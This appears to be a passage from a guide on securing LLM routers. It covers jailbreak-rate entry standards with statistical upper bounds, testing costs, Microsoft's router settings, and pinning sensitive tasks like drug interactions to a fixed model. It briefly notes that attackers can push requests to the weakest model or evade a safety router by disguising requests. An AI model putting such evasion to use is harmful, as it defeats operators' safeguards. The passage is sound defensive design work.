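If a determined user can always reach the weakest model, as they can on a fully controlled router, the operator can still limit how weak that model is. The operator can set an entry standard that every model must meet before the router can choose it, with a minimum quality for each task and a maximum jailbreak success rate.

The standard should apply to the highest rate of harmful answers consistent with the test results, because a bad model can pass a small test by luck. If the limit is 5% and a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 100 test prompts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so it fails. If it gives harmful answers to 2% of 300 prompts, the upper bound is about 4%, so it passes.

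A larger pool takes more testing. Microsoft says its router chose among 18 models in the November 2025 version, up from four in the first version that May. If each model needs 900 prompts, a full test takes 16,200 answers for 18 models and 1,800 for two. A small pool loses little accuracy, since Wang and colleagues found that three models, and usually just two, were enough to come close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty could reach with all 26 of theirs.

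Microsoft lets operators choose which models the router may use, and new models stay out of that selection until the operator adds them. By default, the router chooses among all supported models. The guide lists no version dates for the DeepSeek, Llama and Grok models, so an operator who has tested one of them can't tell from that list whether it has since changed.

The cheapest model may fail the standard. If the cheapest acceptable model costs 0.10 instead of 0.05, the average cost per query rises from 0.24 to 0.28. That 17% increase applies even when there is no attack, and it is about twice what the capped attack adds while it lasts. The standard is worth the extra cost where a harmful or wrong answer has serious consequences, but may not be in a product that only sorts support tickets. A product that sends users to the weak model when they reach a cap needs the standard more than others,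 because honest users will be sent there too.

### A fixed model for sensitive tasks

Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that gets 99% of all queries right but fails every question about drug interactions. That model would meet a target of 99% of the strong model's quality. They recommend a rule that always sends such questions to a named model, whatever the router's score.

They also warn that the most expensive model is not always the best for the task, because a small model trained for a narrow field can outperform a general one in that field. The operator should choose the fixed model by testing the candidates on that task.

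Microsoft's guide recommends the router's Quality mode for critical work such as legal review and medical summaries. That mode still chooses among several models, so text in the query may influence the choice. An operator who wants a fixed model can limit the router to one model, or call that model directly and repeat the filter tests on that route.

The rule works only if the application recognizes that a task is sensitive. If the task has its own feature, such as a drug-interaction checker, the application can recognize it by the feature in use, but a rule tied to the checker doesn't protect someone who asks about drug interactions in a general chat box. If the application has to detect the task from the user's text, the rule becomes a safety router, which an attacker can evade by making the request look ordinary.

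If 5% of traffic goes to a fixed strong model instead of through the router, the average cost in the example rises from 0.24 to 0.278, or 16%. The fixed rule also conflicts with the spending limits. Normally, a request is downgraded when the user has reached the cap or the model is down. For tasks sent to the fixed model, the application should instead return an error or use a second model that has passed the same tests.
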